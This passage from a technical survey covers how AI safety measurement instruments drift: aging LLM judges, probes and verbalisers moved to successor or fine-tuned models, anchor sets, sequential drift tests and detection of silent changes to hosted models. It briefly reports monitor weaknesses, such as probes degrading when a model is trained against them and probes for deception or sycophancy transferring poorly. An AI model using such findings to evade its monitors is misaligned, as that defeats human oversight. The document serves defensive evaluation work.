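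Each older or smaller judge was compared with a newer or larger one by counting the pairs that only the first got right and the pairs that only the second did. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences were significant. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

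The later upgrades may still have changed the verdicts, because the test can miss small gains and two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs. Larger and newer judges were also less affected by the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3 1.7B and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

### When the measured model changes

Keeping the old judge avoids all of these problems, but its training data still get older. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using questions with known answers. They divided chatbots into a weaker, mostly older group that included Gemma 2 9B and a stronger, mostly newer group that included Llama 3.3 70B. They trained judges to pick a correct answer over an incorrect one from the same chatbot.

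On competition mathematics, every judge trained on the weaker chatbots' answers did worse on the stronger chatbots' answers. This held for three base models and three training methods. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the judge's age, because a strong chatbot's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot.

A second comparison avoids that problem by keeping the test answers the same and changing only the training data. Judges trained on the stronger chatbots' answers did better on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. They also did about as well on the older answers as judges trained on the older answers, so retraining on recent answers loses little accuracy on old ones. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, so new test questions can also shorten a judge's useful life.

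These experiments concern mathematics and general knowledge, but safety judges face the same kind of change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that the judges it tested did badly partly because attacks can produce distorted text, unlike the harmful answers the judges had learned to recognise. A more capable chatbot may also hide a harmful detail in a long, careful answer unlike anything in the judge's training set. The sensitivity and specificity measured on the old model's answers would then be wrong, and so would any correction based on them.

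### Why a direction has no fixed meaning

Replacing the measured model affects a probe more directly, because the probe takes that model's activations as input. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and harmful requests give (2, 0) while harmless ones give (−2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. Now suppose the activations are rotated by 90°, to (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the next layer's weights are rotated to match. The next layer computes exactly what it did before, so the model gives the same answers, but the old probe scores every request 0.

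*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the general rule. If h is the activation, W the next layer's weights and Q any rotation, then

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because Q multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ cancels out. *ARO* (2026) adds that a common normalisation step in transformers is compatible with rotations, so one can rotate an entire model without changing its output. The direction (1, 0) therefore has no meaning apart from the weights that read it.

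In practice, this freedom is limited because training tends to produce preferred axes, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes. But nothing makes two separately trained models develop the same ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from work on small transformers, that separately trained models of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation.

### Probes on successor models

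Unlike a model trained from scratch, a fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so the old directions may survive. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

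The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new types of request from the same benchmark. On requests from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the turn didn't predict the change. If the safe and unsafe requests formed two equally round clouds, a turn of 30° would preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, which was more than the cosine of the angle in each case.

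The probes ranked the requests about as well on the reasoning models as on the base models, but their default threshold produced more false alarms. It flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. This looks like a shift in the zero point of the probes' scores.

Transfer also depends on where in the text the probe reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text moved between base and final models with little loss when they read the text itself. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and for one model and set of texts hardly at all. Tsatsos's probes read the end of the request, so their success doesn't show that a probe on the model's answer would transfer. Transfer is harder when the model is fine-tuned against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against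 Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes refitted during such training turned by up to about 90°.

Moving a probe between separately trained models requires a translation. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and found the rotation R that best matched the two sets of activations. After centring each set on its average, R minimises

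Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new model's activations for sentence i. Applying R to the old probe's weights gives a probe for the new model. More flexible translations matched the sentences better but moved the probes less well, partly because they distorted the directions that the probes used.

Across six models from four families, the best simple probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance when the model was replaced, for labels about the request, such as whether it was harmful. They did much worse on sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. The AUROC of probes fitted by logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.62. For simpler probes, which use only the difference in average activations between the two label groups, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

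This is partly because different models comply with different harmful requests, so even a perfect translation of the old probe would predict the old model's behaviour, not the new one's. Deception is also a property of a model's behaviour, so successfully transferring a probe for harmful requests is weak evidence that a deception probe would work on the new model. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the labelled texts are still available.

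### Verbalisers on fine-tuned models

Auditors often use a verbaliser on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained for, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released autoencoders unchanged to 12 such copies, each of which concealed one of three words. The autoencoders' descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions.

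At positions where the text was identical for all three words, the verbalisers' descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time, so the descriptions were not based on the prompt alone.

Heavier retraining can make a verbaliser unusable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variance in fine-tuned models' activations the same autoencoders could reconstruct. Light fine-tuning had little effect on the Gemma models, and reconstruction improved on the Qwen models that concealed a word. Reconstruction became too poor for the autoencoder to be usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses trained adapters to convert activations from other model families,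 but a model's own verbaliser generally does better.

After Llama-3.3-70B was lightly fine-tuned to conceal a word, the explained variance fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts but by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the concealed word. A check on ordinary text would have missed most of the loss on the prompts an auditor cares about. The distance the activations moved was only a rough guide to the loss, since Gemma-3-27B's moved a long way with little loss. Measuring the reconstruction directly needs no labels, so an auditor can do it for any new copy of the model and distrust the descriptions if the result is poor.

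## Detecting a changed instrument

A team can test a new judge before deployment only if it knows that a new judge is coming. Providers can change a model hosted on their own servers without telling anyone, and the first sign may be a shift in the team's results. If a chatbot's reported harm rate rises from 4% to 7%, the cause may be a more dangerous chatbot or a stricter judge.

A team can tell these apart by having the judge repeatedly score an anchor set, whose items never change:

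1. Collect answers similar to those the judge will score, have people label them, and freeze both the answers and the labels.
2. Keep these anchors out of the judge's prompt, its training data and the calibration set. If the team tunes the judge until it does well on the anchors, they no longer show how it handles other answers.
3. Have the judge score the anchors several times at the start, and store the scores. The differences between these runs show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
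4. Rescore the anchors on a schedule, with the same prompt, settings and parser that the team currently uses for its real measurements.
5. Compare the new scores with the stored ones. For a yes-or-no judge, compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average.

The current chatbot doesn't write the anchors, so a change in the chatbot can't affect their scores. If the scores shift by more than they usually vary between runs, something in the instrument has changed.

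| Scores on anchors | Scores on new answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No detectable change |
| Steady | Shifted | The chatbot changed, or people are asking it different things |
| Shifted | Shifted | The judge changed, and the chatbot may have changed too |
| Shifted | Steady | The judge changed, and a change in the chatbot may be hiding the effect |

The team can detect a shift in the average score without the human labels, since the labels stay fixed and cancel out of the comparison. But it needs the labels to find out whether the judge got better or worse, and to estimate the judge's new error rates.

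### Checking at any time

Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data, so a monitoring team that tests repeatedly has another chance of a false alarm with each look. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test at the 5% level every time a new anchor score arrived. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such streams of summaries.

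Li's alternative is an e-process, which works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each anchor score arrives, that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler can't expect to make money, even by using past scores to set the stakes. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the judge has changed.

For scores between 0 and 1, let g be (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2, and let q be the average of g over the anchors at the start. Each new anchor score multiplies the gambler's money by

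1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the stake, chosen before g is known. Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the judge becomes harsher and g falls to 0.4 on every anchor, the money grows by 10% each time and passes 100 after 49 anchors. A second gambler bets on the judge becoming more lenient.

A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 limits the chance of a false alarm. In a fair game where the money can't go below zero, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Because this limit holds however long the game lasts, the team can check after every anchor and stop whenever it likes. For chatbot answers, Li ran ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five rating criteria. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

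Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th, running each condition 60 times. At every fifth item, the judge also rescored one of 200 anchors, drawn at random. Another e-process monitored the scores of ordinary items for a fall in quality. Since a harsher judge also lowers those scores, the system waited before attributing a fall to the product. It attributed the fall to the judge if the anchor alarm came before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it.

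In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and scored slightly more leniently. The monitor flagged the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 alarms on chatbot answers probably came before the change, because a separate comparison in the paper reports 97% detection. The median alarm on chatbot answers came 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores, after the change. The monitor never flagged the product, partly because only falling scores can trigger the product alarm and a more lenient judge raises scores.

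A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the scores on ordinary items. In half of the runs, the product also got worse. With a wait of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. With a wait of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers.

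With too few anchors, the monitor can produce a confident but wrong diagnosis. With 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, and the shorter wait, it attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product. Even with enough anchors, an alarm about the judge doesn't rule out a change in the product, because the rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms come close together. The team has to recalibrate the judge before it can trust the product's scores again.

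### An audit of essay graders

Li's data concern the quality of answers and summaries, but the largest set of version changes in this area comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays on the 0–1,000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses.

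Severity here means the average difference between a model's scores and the human scores. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge takes 189 points off every essay, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not notice the difference in severity. On the English essays, the models' severities spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

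The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed significantly in all five.

| Older model | Newer model | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. The Sonnet models became more lenient and then much harsher, so the effect of one upgrade does not reliably predict the effect of the next. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and some of each shift could come from the software that serves the model.

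Agreement with people also changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that upgrades would change severity but not agreement. Tracking agreement can therefore reveal an upgrade, but less efficiently than tracking severity. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift and would not have shown its direction.

Comparing the old and new scores of the same essays worked better. With 20 essays, this monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift took about 100 essays to detect reliably, because the shift varied widely between essays. Even for the pair with the least variation, the shift on individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 points, so the average over 20 essays has a margin of error of about 22 points, compared with about 9 points for 100. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistration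 and ran it by resampling scores already collected, so it didn't catch any upgrade as it happened.

### What the anchor essays recovered

Anchors can also correct a judge's scores. Sunkavalli subtracted each model's average error on the anchors from its scores on other essays. Without this correction, the typical error was 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167 points, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160. Thirty to 100 anchors therefore gave nearly all the improvement this correction could provide. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays.

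The error that remains after correction still affects pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed on Nova Lite's scores but passed on the human scores. Correction with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing on the human scores. The human scores are also a rough standard, since they came from websites where students submit practice essays.

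The correction worked much better for averages. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students would appear to decline by 133 points even if they had not changed. Correcting each version with 100 anchors reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

A harm judge would probably need more anchors than an essay grader. Essay scores spread over a wide scale, so even a modest change in severity affects many of them, but when a yes-or-no judge changes, only the answers near its dividing line switch labels. Suppose an update makes a judge start flagging 7.5% of the anchors and stop flagging another 2.5%, raising the flagged share by five points. Detecting this change with 80% probability takes about 300 anchors.

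### What anchors miss

Anchors reveal a change only on items similar to them. If an update makes a judge more lenient about cyberattacks and the anchors are mostly about drugs and violence, the anchors' scores may hardly change. Li's monitor pools all topics, partly because separate monitors for each topic would have fewer anchors each. Pooling makes it weaker at detecting a change confined to one topic.

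The anchors can also go out of date. If a company revises its policy on drug advice, some of the frozen labels will be wrong under the new policy, and a judge that follows it will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

Fresh labels help with both problems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that had people label about 300 new items every week. The sample included items the judge had accepted, sent for revision and rejected, with extra weight on newly added ones. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, but the reviewers found failures that the agreement figures alone would not have revealed, and these called for changes to the grading rubric. Fresh items can't replace anchors, though, because a fall in agreement may mean only that the new items are harder.

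A third problem is that the anchors and their labels may get into the training data of the judge's next version, which may then score the anchors well and everything else badly. Sunkavalli looked for such leaks by giving models the first 150 words of essays and comparing their continuations with the real text. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection was flagged, but the check is weak because a model can learn from an essay without being able to recite it. Keeping the anchors private lowers the risk, but a team using a hosted judge still sends them to the provider each time it rescores them.

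### Unannounced changes in hosted models

Human-labelled anchors are expensive, and a team may want a cheaper check that it can run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hosted models the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. These values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares their averages in two periods:

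S = average over tokens of |average log probability in period 1 − average log probability in period 2|

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for more than four months. They counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

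Most of these changes remain unexplained. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may not matter to a user, and one seems to have altered only how the provider turned tokens into text. The method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return.

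*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. At temperature zero, a model usually begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. To find such prompts, the method sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that get different replies.

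They then monitor up to five of these prompts with three requests each. A single prompt would not be enough because, if the tie is even, an unchanged model still gives the same token on all three requests a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A team that used the first model as its judge and hadn't read the changelog would have been measuring with a different model that was twice the size.

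Neither method shows whether a judge's verdicts have changed, because a model can start its reply to "x" differently and still grade answers as before. An alarm is therefore a reason to rescore the anchors immediately. The methods also can't detect a change in the team's own prompt or parser.

### Pinning, archiving and overlap

Pinning means requesting a fixed, usually dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. It prevents surprise upgrades, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

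A pinned version can also become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's audit, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and began refusing requests from accounts like Sunkavalli's. The model had scored the Portuguese essays but not yet the English ones, so the audit has no usable English results for it. Sunkavalli had set aside 12 essays for checking the models' identity, and all 12 requests failed. Any other request would have failed too, so the incident didn't test whether those essays could reveal a subtler change.

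A team that stores an open model's weights should also store the software that runs them, so that it can repeat an old measurement years later. It can also compare a hosted version of the model with the stored copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether a hosted model behaves like an authentic copy that the user runs locally. The test's queries don't follow an obvious pattern, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise them and send them to the real model.

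When a team has to replace its judge, it can run the old and new ones on the same answers for a while. This overlap shows how much of any jump in the results comes from the judge. It also lets the team rescore important old results, or find out that the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The team has to do this before the provider retires the old model, so waiting for the retirement notice may leave little time.

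Logs let a team trace a change afterwards. A useful log contains the exact prompt, the model's identifier, the provider, the settings, the parser version and the judge's full replies. If someone later changes the parser, the team can run the new one on the stored replies and see which labels change, without calling the judge again.

Changes to a prompt need checking, just as changes to a model do. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to a prompt that asked Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions from supplied documents. The number of replies that passed the content and citation checks fell from 26 of 30 to 9. The model was not acting as a judge, but well-meant edits can harm a judge's prompt in the same way. Commey recommends giving every prompt a version number and rerunning a fixed set of 50 to 200 test cases after each change.

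Published scores need a record of changes too, such as the change log in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

### Official guidance on automated graders

The most detailed official advice comes from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside organisations that test AI models. It recommends that they:

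- use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models, versions or points in time
- check a judge against human judgements on a representative sample
- consider using several judges or rubrics, and methods such as prediction-powered inference
- keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model under test, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings
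- give each version of an evaluation a number, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it

The guide also warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state that is hard to detect from overall results. It advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences. It doesn't explain how to replace a grader that a provider has retired. It mainly covers capability tests and leaves out red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, where safety teams often use judges.

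The guide builds on *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described the practices as voluntary and invited public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical method for assessing a judge while answering the main research question, instead of in a separate study. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The method uses Bayesian generalised linear models, which represent each score as a combination of factors and estimate how uncertain each factor's effect is. A team could include the judge's version as one of the factors, provided that both versions had scored some of the same answers.
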